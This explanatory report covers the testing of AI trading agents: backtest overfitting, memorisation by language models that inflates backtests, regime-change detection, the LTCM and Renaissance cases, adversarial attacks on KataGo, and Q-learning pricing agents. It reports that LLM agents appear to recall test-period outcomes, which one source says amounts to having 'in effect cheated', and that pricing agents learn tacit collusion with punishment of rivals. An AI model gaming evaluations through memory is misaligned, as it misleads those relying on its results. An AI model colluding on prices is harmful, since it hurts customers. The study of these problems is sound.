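**The firm should split the data by time.** It should train the agent on the oldest years, choose among settings on the next ones, and test its choice once on the newest. If it split the days at random, neighbouring days with much the same news would end up on both sides of the split. Because the agent holds positions for five trading days on average, the firm should also leave a gap between the periods so that few trades span two of them. Even rescaling the inputs by their average over the whole record would leak information from the future.

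A sealed final year provides uncontaminated data, but a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of 1.0. An agent with a true ratio of 0.9 would fall short of the risk-free rate in 18% of such tests, while an agent with no skill would beat it half the time. The test can therefore catch a gross failure but can't confirm a ratio of 2.0. If the firm looks at the result, adjusts the agent and tests again, that year becomes part of the data used to choose the agent.

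Researchers should count every run that could have influenced their choice of strategy, including those with different random seeds or lists of shares and versions that a colleague abandoned. Software should log these runs automatically, especially where an AI agent writes and revises strategies by itself. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, recommends a fixed limit on such revisions and warns against using results from the test period to decide when to stop revising.

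Versions that trade almost identically should count for less when calculating the luck benchmark. If the 1,000 versions fall into ten groups of near-copies, the benchmark drops from 1.45 to roughly 0.69.

The **deflated Sharpe ratio**, which Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014, is a score between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the firm subtracts the luck benchmark from the measured ratio, divides by the standard error and finds the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the result. Here the result is (2.0 − 1.45)/0.447 = 1.23, which gives a score of 0.89, or about 0.87 with the skewed returns described above. Both scores are below the usual threshold of 0.95.

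The score measures how confidently the firm can place the agent's true ratio above 1.45. This is a stricter standard than ruling out luck, so the score can be low even though the agent had only a 0.4% chance of reaching 2.0 by luck. An agent with a true ratio of 0.9 would usually fail but would still be worth having, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent is worthless. It is a reason to commit less money and collect more data.

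A fee that is too low favours the versions that trade most, so the firm should recalculate all 1,000 results with measured costs before choosing a version. More years of data would not correct this error, because the same wrong fee applies in every year.

Choosing shares only from today's large companies also distorts a backtest, because it leaves out companies that failed. Estimates of this distortion range from 0.1% to 0.9% a year, according to *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025). For a firm that also sells shares short, the backtest could overstate or understate returns, because the firm might have profited by shorting the companies that failed.

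### How strategies did after their backtests

Quantopian was an online platform where people wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on later prices. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results. For annual returns, the correlation was negative.

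Much of this result could be noise, so it doesn't prove that backtests are useless. A Sharpe ratio measured over about eight months of later prices has a standard error of 1.2. If true Sharpe ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the firm's example, and stayed the same in the later period, a five-year backtest would still explain only about 4% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Wiecki and colleagues also found better evidence of overfitting: the more backtests an algorithm's developer had run, the further its later performance fell short of them.

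Commercial products did badly too. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez (2017) studied 215 "alternative beta" strategies that investment banks had designed and sold. These strategies follow published rules to earn returns from patterns such as momentum. The study compared each strategy's backtest with its live period and tested whether complexity made overfitting worse (summarised in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, 2018). The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

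Some of that fall probably comes from imitators, higher costs and changed markets rather than overfitting, but the firm would face those problems too. A 73% cut would reduce its 2.0 to 0.54, or 2.7 million dollars a year. A range from that to the earlier estimate of 4.4 million seems sensible for planning.

### When a model has read about the test period

The firm's agent was trained only on prices, so splitting the data by date keeps the test years out of its training. A date split isn't enough for a language model, because even if the firm withholds every article published after a simulated trade, the model's parameters may still contain information about what happened next. Researchers call this parametric look-ahead bias.

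*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The researchers compared six months of 2021 with the second half of 2024 because the market gained just over 13% in both. In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower and their total returns 50–72% lower. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing news or replacing prices with random ones, 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same.

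Such agents kept between a quarter and a half of their returns, so the paper's conclusion that they recite history instead of trading is too strong. Sharpe ratios from six months also have a standard error of 1.4, and the agents' developers may have tuned them to earlier markets. The predictions that stayed the same when inputs were altered are stronger evidence of recall, though a sensible trader might also ignore some of those inputs.

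Remembering past prices does not guarantee a profit either. Li, Kim and colleagues tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over 2004 to 2024, using the companies that were in the S&P 500 index at each date. On randomly chosen shares, holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Four standard reinforcement-learning methods scored between 0.09 and 0.18. These methods traded one share at a time and could not sell short, so the results are weak evidence about the firm's agent, but they are a poor record for the approach.

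FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla over about six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran it on the same dates, they got 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller model. They did not correct for the language models' memory of that period, which should have improved the results.

One likely reason it didn't help more is that models remember famous companies best. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces a way to reduce the effect of this memory. For each word, the method runs the model twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt to recall what happened. It then subtracts some of the second set of word scores from the first, and subtracts more when the model seems unusually sure about that date.

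With the model Qwen2.5-14B, this subtraction cut simulated returns for 2010–2020 by an average of 45% on five very large companies, 27% on a mid-sized company and 1% on a small one. For 2025, after the model's training ended, average returns on the large companies hardly changed. This pattern fits well with the model relying on memory, but the subtraction may also remove some legitimate reasoning, and nobody can observe what the model would have done without its memory.

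Li, Wang and Ma ranked 11 models by their 2010–2020 results and compared that ranking with the models' 2025 ranking. The average correlation was 0.78 with no correction and 0.85 with the new method. Simpler fixes lowered the correlation, to 0.55 when they hid company names and to 0.48 when they told the models more firmly not to use hindsight. A single year is a noisy standard for ranking models, so the improvement from 0.78 to 0.85 is weak evidence for the new method.

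Language models seem to have some real forecasting ability. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) examines a model's predictions, made from transcripts, of how much companies will invest. After the training cutoff, the part of the signal linked to memorised outcomes disappeared, but the forecasts still had predictive power, with an estimate 3.4 times its standard error.

### Finding where a model's memory ends

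A firm could limit its tests to dates after the model's training ended, but it needs to know when that was. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that a developer's stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model has seen no later facts. Live web searches and articles revised after publication can also leak later facts into a test.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured each model's cutoff directly. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026 and looked for the month when the model's accuracy finished dropping to a lower level. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this was June 2026, four months after the stated cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the stated and measured dates agreed.

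Four models then ranked US shares and funds by expected return. After the measured cutoff, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell by 0.33 relative to an older model, a drop that chance would produce only about 0.5% of the time. In China the fall was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Sol's recall of company earnings dropped from 87% to 31%, but its forecasts from documents available at the time did not worsen measurably more than the older model's. So leakage depends on the task. However, the ranking test had only three months of data after the cutoff for three of the four models.

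If the firm used Sol to read news, by early December 2026 it would have about five clean months of data, from July to November. A Sharpe ratio from five months has a standard error of about 1.5. Reducing the error to 0.5 would take four years of data, and by then the firm would almost certainly want a newer model. Live contests between language models avoid the memory problem but start with equally short records.

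Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with a series of models with different cutoff dates, which makes long clean backtests possible. These models are competitive with others of their size, but they are small, so their backtest results may be weak evidence of how a much larger commercial model would perform.

An agent that collects its own data needs further checks. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses ordinary programs to inspect an agent's data and backtest, and fails any run that uses information from after the simulated date. The firm could add a similar check cheaply, but it would not detect facts stored in the model's parameters.

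### What published studies disclose

Many published results leave out what a reader would need to judge them. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies in which an agent's trading decisions were tested in a backtest, simulation or live market. They counted how many reported each of four basic facts:

| Reported in the study | Earlier search (19 studies) | Later search (61 studies) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
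| Split of the data by time | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Choice of shares, including failed companies | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| When and how orders execute | 11 | 36 | 47 |

Xia and colleagues caution against reading the difference between the two searches as a dramatic improvement. The earlier search ended in March 2026 and covered several databases, while the later one covered a single preprint server. They also checked the coding of the earlier group more carefully than that of the later group.

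Overall, 30 studies gave no time split and 33 gave no trading costs. A study counts as reporting costs even if its costs are unrealistic.

### JPMorgan's 20 simulated years

On 9 July 2026, JPMorgan Chase strategists led by Thomas Salopek published a test of eight AI agents. The agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Chinese financial news report *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (中财网, 2026). They classified the economy into four states based on growth and inflation, and moved money between shares and bonds accordingly. In a simulation of the past 20 years, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, with lower volatility. All eight beat that portfolio after adjustment for risk, and also beat the bank's existing rule-based model.

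Luck could produce a lead of this size. Suppose an agent without skill typically earns 3 percentage points more or less than the standard portfolio in any one year. Over 20 years, its average yearly difference would have a standard error of 0.67 points, and the best of eight such agents would lead by about 0.95 points. It is more impressive that all eight won, which would happen once in 256 tries if each had an independent 50% chance. But the agents used the same history and models from only two companies, so their results were probably far from independent.

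Memory is the more serious problem. These models were trained on many accounts of the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, and an agent that recognised just those two episodes could have moved into bonds at the right time. Shaw (2026) reported in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the systems had in effect cheated.

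The bank warned that its simulations don't prove AI can consistently beat the market, and PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) quotes the strategists as "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". That caution seems right, because a test that rules out memory would have to start after the models' measured cutoffs, and the economy may not have changed state even once in the few months since then.

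## Testing against a change in market conditions

The estimates so far all assume that the agent's true Sharpe ratio stays the same once trading starts. If market conditions change, the ratio may drop to zero or below, and the firm would have to detect the drop from daily returns that are mostly noise.

### A market with two regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a model of such changes, which he used to date American recessions. In the model's simplest form, the market is always in one of two regimes, and nobody can directly observe which. The return on day t is m(S) + v(S) · e, where S is the current regime, m(S) and v(S) are its average return and volatility, and e is random noise. Each regime has a fixed probability of continuing to the next day. If that probability is 0.996, the regime lasts 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 trading days on average, or about a year.

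Suppose that shares tend to recover from sharp drops in one regime and keep falling in the other, and that each regime holds half the time. Trading on the right pattern earns the firm 15 million dollars a year before costs, trading on the wrong one loses 15 million, and costs are 5 million either way. A third policy ignores the pattern and earns a little from something else. The yearly results, in millions of dollars, are:

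| Policy | Shares recover | Shares keep falling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares that dropped | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Sell them short | −20 | +10 | −5 |
| Ignore the pattern | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the agent can't tell the regimes apart, training favours the third policy, which earns the most on average but, in each regime, earns 9 million less than the policy specialised for that regime. If shares recovered in more than 70% of the training data, training would instead favour buying them, and the agent would lose 20 million in a year under the other regime.

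An agent with a memory can do better, even with a frozen policy, because it can estimate the current regime. Suppose it starts by giving each regime a 50% probability, and the shares that dropped then gain 315,000 dollars before costs, which is one typical daily swing. The average daily gain is 0.19 of that swing in the recovery regime and −0.19 in the other, so this result is e^(2 × 0.19) = 1.46 times as likely in the recovery regime. The agent's probability for the recovery regime rises to 1.46/2.46, or 59%. It repeats the calculation every day, with a small correction for the chance that the regime changed overnight.

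This only works for regimes in the training data. If a regime never occurred, the recorded prices can't be used to estimate its average return or volatility. Suppose a third regime begins, in which a sharp drop predicts neither recovery nor further falls. The agent still has to divide its probability between the two, so it trades on one useless pattern or the other and pays 5 million dollars a year in costs.

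Even familiar regimes provide few examples. If regimes last a year on average, five years of prices contain only about five changes.

### How long a change takes to notice

A standard way to detect a change is the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum. Suppose the firm believes that its agent has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 and wants to know if the ratio drops to zero. It would do the following every day:

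1. Subtract the day's gain above the risk-free rate from 20,000 dollars, which is halfway between the expected 40,000 and zero.
2. Multiply the result, in millions of dollars, by 0.4. This gives the logarithm of how much more likely the day's gain is under a ratio of zero than under 2.0.
3. Add this number to a running score, and reset the score to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold, h.

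A loss of 315,000 dollars adds 0.134 to the CUSUM score, while an average day for a healthy agent subtracts 0.008. A simpler test, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that CUSUM performs much better than the Shewhart chart when the change is small because it also uses past observations. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), the score also helps to date the change, which probably happened between the last time the score was zero and the alarm.

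The firm has to choose h. A low threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. If the agent's gains follow Brownian motion, a random path with a steady drift, exact formulas exist for both. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the average time to a false alarm and the average delay after a real change as

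(2/d²)(e^h − h − 1) and (2/d²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

Here d is the drop in the yearly Sharpe ratio, so d = 2. If the firm accepts one false alarm in ten years, it needs e^h − h − 1 = 20, so h is about 3.2. The delay is 0.5 × (0.04 + 3.2 − 1), or about 1.1 years. By then the firm has missed about 11 million dollars of expected profit.

Section by section, the firm's estimate of its agent has come down from 2.0, and a weaker agent takes longer to check. The table shows the average delay, in years, after the ratio drops to zero:

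| Ratio before the drop | One false alarm in 2 years | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.54 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

With the more plausible ratio of 0.9, the firm would on average trade a worthless agent for 2.7 years before the alarm.

Ramtin and colleagues restate the known result that no test on the same returns with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The worst case, as defined by the statistician Gary Lorden, combines the least favourable date for the change with the least favourable history before it (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024). For CUSUM, this is a change that comes while the score is at zero. To detect changes faster, the firm needs other evidence, such as trading costs or whether individual shares still recover after a drop.

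The delay also depends on how far the ratio falls. With the threshold of 3.2, the alarm takes about 2.5 years to trigger if the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and about eight months if it falls to −1.0. The firm loses 3.4 million dollars on average during those eight months. All these figures assume constant volatility, so a period of larger daily swings would cause extra false alarms.

Many firms simply watch the current drawdown. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculate how bad a drawdown can get through luck alone. On any given date, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 has a 5% chance of being more than 0.75 times its yearly volatility below its peak, which is $3.75 million for the firm. If the ratio is 0.9, that threshold rises to $8.3 million, and there is a 5% chance that the drawdown has lasted more than about 2.6 years.

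These limits apply to a single date, so they are too strict for a firm that checks every day. A healthy agent with a ratio of 2.0 would cross the 3.75 million limit after about two years on average. Rej and colleagues think managers and investors underestimate how long and deep normal drawdowns can be. After ten years, a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown that has already lasted seven years.

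### What each response costs if nothing has changed

Because false alarms are common, the firm should compare responses partly by what they cost when the market is still the same.

**Retraining on recent data** helps only once the new market conditions have produced enough data. If conditions haven't changed and the firm trains and selects its agent using only the last year, it discards four years of useful evidence. Under the earlier assumptions for the 1,000 versions, real differences explain 44% of the variation in five-year results but only 14% in one-year results. The winning version would have an expected true ratio of about 0.5 instead of 0.9, which costs the firm roughly 2 million dollars a year.

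**Switching between policies** is faster, because each policy is ready in advance. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) describes the trade-off between a slow regime classifier, which keeps the wrong policy after a change, and a fast one, which switches when it shouldn't. In the two-regime example, the wrong specialist does $30 million a year worse than the right one, so a mistaken switch that lasts 20 trading days costs about $2.4 million.

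A system can also shift weight gradually between policies. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) does this with several frozen language-model agents, weighting each one according to a continuous score for the state of the market. Gradual changes reduce the harm from a single mistake, but reweighting won't help if all the agents are wrong about a new regime.

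**An adaptive policy** keeps changing as it trades. A very simple one trades only if the strategy's gains over the past year are above the risk-free rate. If the true ratio stays at 0.9, this policy is out of the market 18% of the time and gives up about $0.8 million a year. If the ratio drops to zero, it still trades about half the time. More complicated policies update their neural networks while they trade, so the policy now trading is different from the one the firm tested.

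Taking smaller positions has the most predictable cost. Halving positions halves the expected gain, from about 4.5 million dollars a year to 2.25 million at a ratio of 0.9. It also roughly halves the losses in any market regime, including one nobody has recorded, and the firm doesn't have to detect a change in regime first.

For this firm, starting with small positions and cutting them further after an alarm seems better than switching to an opposite policy. If the firm halves its positions for three months after a false alarm, it loses about $0.6 million of expected profit, a quarter of the cost of the 20-day mistaken switch.

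### Experiments with "changing" markets

Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, trained a market-making agent under what they call non-stationary conditions. Their simulator varies the price trend, the spread, the volatility and the timing of orders during the day. They trained the agent on 10,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 more. It earned an annualized 1.31%, compared with 0.76% for a standard formula that is optimal in a simpler market and −0.56% for holding the asset.

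The agent's lead over the formula could be luck. If the published volatilities measure the spread of results across the 100 test days, the difference is only about one standard error.

The larger problem is that known equations generate all the changes. The trend and the spread fluctuate but always return towards fixed averages, and the tests used the same settings as the training, so the agent faced the same distribution of conditions it had trained on. The experiment is useful evidence that an agent can cope with fluctuating conditions, but it doesn't test a regime change, because none of the underlying settings shifted. Zimmer and Costa could have tested one by moving the average spread or trend outside its training range.

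The bubble experiment by Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing a change in market conditions, because some of their agents had never encountered a bubble in training. But the researchers built both the markets with bubbles and the markets without them.

*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management* cites a 2025 study by Wang and Liu that assigned different reinforcement-learning agents to different market conditions and reported better Sharpe ratios in commodity and futures markets. These results are encouraging, but a historical test can only include conditions that have already occurred. Researchers may also have defined the conditions after seeing the whole price history, which would make switching between agents look easier than it is.

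The firm can run a stricter test by keeping an entire episode, such as a crash and the recovery after it, out of training and using it only for testing. It should do this for several episodes, because an agent that survives one may happen to hold the right shares. It can also reverse the patterns in its simulator and record how much the agent loses before the CUSUM alarm goes off. Both tests give a loss in dollars that the firm can compare with its capital, but they don't give the probability of a new regime.

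### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The risk model at Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had the same weakness as a reinforcement-learning policy trained on too few market regimes. John Meriwether, a former bond trader at Salomon Brothers, founded the fund, which began trading in 1994. Its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in 1997. *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* (Fleming and Liu) gives the fund's yearly returns from 1994 to 1997 as 20%, 43%, 41% and 17%.

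The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, describes several of its bets on price gaps, drawing on interviews with the fund's partners and other traders:

- **Government bonds.** Newly issued US Treasury bonds usually cost slightly more than nearly identical older ones. A trader could sell the new bonds short, buy the old ones and wait for the prices to converge.
- **Swap spreads.** A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. LTCM bet on the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on government bonds. One such position was worth 5 billion dollars and required only 100–125 million of the fund's own capital.
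- **Paired shares.** Royal Dutch and Shell divided a single group's income in a fixed ratio, but Royal Dutch shares were about 8% too expensive by that ratio. LTCM bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short.
- **Stock-index options.** The prices of five-year options implied that the S&P 500 would have a yearly volatility of 20% or more, while its actual volatility had been 10–13% for years. LTCM sold these options.

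Each gap was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make it worth trading. At the end of 1997 the fund returned 2.7 billion dollars to investors, leaving 4.8 billion of capital, but apparently didn't reduce its positions. By 31 August 1998 it held over 125 billion dollars of assets, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). That was more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year and about 54 times its remaining capital. It also had futures, swaps and options on underlying amounts of about 1.4 trillion dollars, though such totals greatly overstate the money at risk.

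LTCM's leverage was not unusual on Wall Street. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, put it at 28 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 at Goldman Sachs and 22 to 1 at Morgan Stanley. But the SEC told GAO that the banks' assets were less volatile, and the banks had other sources of income.

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on some of its debt. Investors moved to the safest and most easily sold assets. The price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow widened almost everywhere at once, and forced selling by funds with similar positions widened them further.

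| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1 January | 4.8 |
| 31 July | 4.1 |
| 31 August | 2.3 |
| Late September, before the rescue | about 0.4 |

On 21 August alone, the fund lost 550 million dollars. In late September, 14 banks and brokerage firms put in 3.6 billion dollars in exchange for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged the deal but lent no money.

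LTCM wrongly assumed, among other things, that its trades were largely independent. MacKenzie reports that the correlations between positions had been 0.1 or less over five years of data. LTCM used about 0.3 in its risk model to be safe, but correlations rose to about 0.7 in the crisis. The fund held 13 major positions. If these had been equally large, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the portfolio's volatility by about 43%.

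Higher correlations would raise the model's yearly volatility from 14.5% to about 21%, or 6% a month. The fund's 44% loss in August was still more than seven times that monthly figure, so higher correlations can't explain it by themselves. The individual gaps must also have moved much further than the model allowed. The Royal Dutch premium, for example, exceeded 17% at times.

LTCM also assumed it could reduce its positions when it needed to, but they were too large. The Working Group found that many markets had become so hard to trade in that selling quickly caused further losses.

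LTCM's partners deliberately raised the correlations in their models and tested the portfolio against imagined disasters such as a stock market crash and an Italian default. MacKenzie therefore rejects the popular explanation that they had blind faith in the models. This makes the case more worrying for a trading firm, because LTCM did add a safety margin, but added it to figures from five years that contained no such crisis.

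Faster detection would probably not have saved the fund. The loss on 21 August was about 15 times the daily volatility in its risk model, so any sensible alarm would have gone off that day. The Working Group also notes that the managers saw the trouble in daily valuations well before the capital ran out. They couldn't sell without making it worse.

Many of the trades might have paid off eventually. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) reports that the new owners had their 3.6 billion dollars back by December 1999. The Royal Dutch premium disappeared in 2001. In hindsight, some of the changes in 1998 look more like a temporary crisis than a lasting regime change, but the fund had too much leverage to hold its positions until that became clear.

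The trading firm is in a much safer position because it has leverage of 1 and holds shares in large US companies, which it normally replaces every five days. It would take a year or more to detect a change in market conditions, and the losses in that time would be painful, but it could survive them. At leverage of 25, it would have to rely on selling in time, as LTCM did.

### Renaissance in 2020

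The funds of Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm that trades by computer model, had very different results in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The three for outside investors lost 19%, 32% and 31%, according to investor letters cited in Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. Medallion, the fund for current and former partners, gained 76%, one of its investors told Institutional Investor (*Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*).

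Most of the largest public fund's underperformance came after the crash. The fund lost 14% in the first quarter, when the S&P 500 fell almost 20%. From April to December, it lost about another 6% while the index gained 47%. Renaissance told clients that it had hedged too little in March and too much from April to June, because its models "overcompensated" for the original trouble. The models responded to a real change that then reversed, which is the risk of adapting quickly.

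The Medallion investor attributed the difference partly to speed. The public fund held positions for six months to a year, while Medallion held them for much less time and could adapt to the rebound. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed investor, and Medallion also used more leverage, which increased its gains as markets recovered. The funds shared software and senior managers but traded very differently, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of faster adaptation.

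Other computer-driven funds had mixed results. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reports that one Two Sigma fund lost 23% through October, while D.E. Shaw's main fund gained about 15%. An index of 480 such funds lost only about 1%, so the pandemic didn't cause trading models in general to fail.

Renaissance gave its clients two explanations. In September 2020 it wrote that models trained on historical data should be expected to perform abnormally in an abnormal year. In December it wrote that its model predicted some results this bad in a track record as long as the firm's. One year of returns is too little to tell whether the results came from a change in the market, as the first explanation implies, or from bad luck. Without waiting for more data, clients asked for at least 5 billion dollars back between December and early February.

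## Testing against opponents the agent has not met

An agent can fail because the other traders change, even if market conditions stay the same. For instance, a new firm may start trading the same shares, or a rival may replace its software. In some games, self-play can in theory protect an agent against every possible opponent, but markets lack the features this protection depends on.

### When an equilibrium protects a player

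A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random, a third of the time. Anyone who plays this way breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows the strategy.

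Every two-player zero-sum game offers similar protection. If the agent plays its half of an equilibrium, the opponent can't improve its own average result by switching to another strategy, by the definition of an equilibrium. The opponent gains only what the agent loses, so the switch can't make the agent's average result worse. In a fair game, the agent therefore can't lose on average against any opponent.

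Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Real Go programs only approximate one, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

The proof fails if both players can lose at once. Suppose two market makers can each quote prices in only one of two shares. If they choose different shares, each earns 5,000 dollars a day. If they choose the same share, they compete, and each earns 1,000. The table shows the agent's earnings and then the rival's, in thousands of dollars:

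| | Rival chooses share A | Rival chooses share B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses share A | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Agent chooses share B | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |

An agent whose training partner settled on B learns to choose A and earns $5,000. If it meets an agent from another training run that also learned A, both earn $1,000, although each is playing its half of an equilibrium. Choosing by coin toss every day would guarantee the agent $3,000 on average, but training with a partner that always chose B gave it no reason to learn this.

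The guarantee can fail with three players, even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. All three choosing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses two dollars. But if two players switch to tails together, the one who stays with heads loses two dollars.

Markets have many traders, whose payoffs don't add up to zero. Exchanges charge fees, companies pay dividends, and a pension fund may gladly accept a slightly worse price to sell quickly.

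An agent can play very well even when its training method doesn't guarantee it. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas Hold'em over 10,000 hands. It had learned by self-play, which offers no such guarantee in a six-player game, so the evidence of its strength came from playing strong opponents it had not trained against. A trading firm also has to rely on tests of this kind, but it can't arrange a long trial against the best traders in its market.

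### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a program that had reached an equilibrium would be safe against any opponent. Wang and colleagues tested how safe KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is in practice. They trained other programs, called adversaries, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

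The best adversary won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversaries lose to most amateurs. They beat KataGo under the normal rules by steering it into positions it badly misjudges. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

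Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- **Examples of the weakness.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original adversary. A retrained adversary then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at a high search setting.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against it at a moderate search setting.
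- **A different type of neural network.** It had the same weakness.

Given the third result, self-play is a likely cause. An agent that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so keeping those blind spots doesn't hurt its results. Tseng and colleagues suspect this but have not proved it.

A trading agent would be harder to attack than KataGo. The Go adversaries could query KataGo's network freely and play a frozen copy any number of times, while a rival trader sees mostly anonymous orders. The Go results are therefore weak evidence about how often a trading agent would meet such an opponent, but much better evidence that an excellent record, even against champions, does not limit how much an agent can lose to the next opponent.

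More varied training opponents probably help. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. When each new program had to compete against as many as ten of its predecessors instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners fell by 77%. But this doesn't guarantee that the winners will do well against unrelated programs. *PoolFlip* (2025), a paper on a cyber-defence game, cites earlier findings that skills transfer best when new opponents fall within the range of the training opponents. A trading firm can train its agent against a wider range of opponents, but it doesn't know what range of traders the agent will meet in the real market.

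### Pricing agents that learned to suit one partner

Experiments with pricing agents isolate the effect of an unfamiliar opponent, because researchers can change an agent's partner and leave everything else alone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms with similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Customers can buy from either firm or from neither, and firm i sells

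qᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.473, and each firm earns 0.223. If the firms acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 each. But if one firm charges 1.473 while the other charges 1.925, the cheaper firm earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. Each firm can therefore gain by undercutting the monopoly price, at least for one round.

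Each agent uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimated values for its 15 possible prices in each of 225 states. A state is the pair of prices from the previous round. In the main experiment, after each round, the agent moves its estimate for the state and price just used 15% of the way towards that round's profit plus 0.95 times the best estimate for the next state. The agent chooses prices at random early on, then does so less and less often.

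The agents learned to charge high prices without instructions or communication. Calvano and colleagues measure this by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit, and it averaged about 85%. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a round, the other agent cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers interpret this response as punishment, which would make undercutting unprofitable.

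They also gave the trained agents new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain dropped to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

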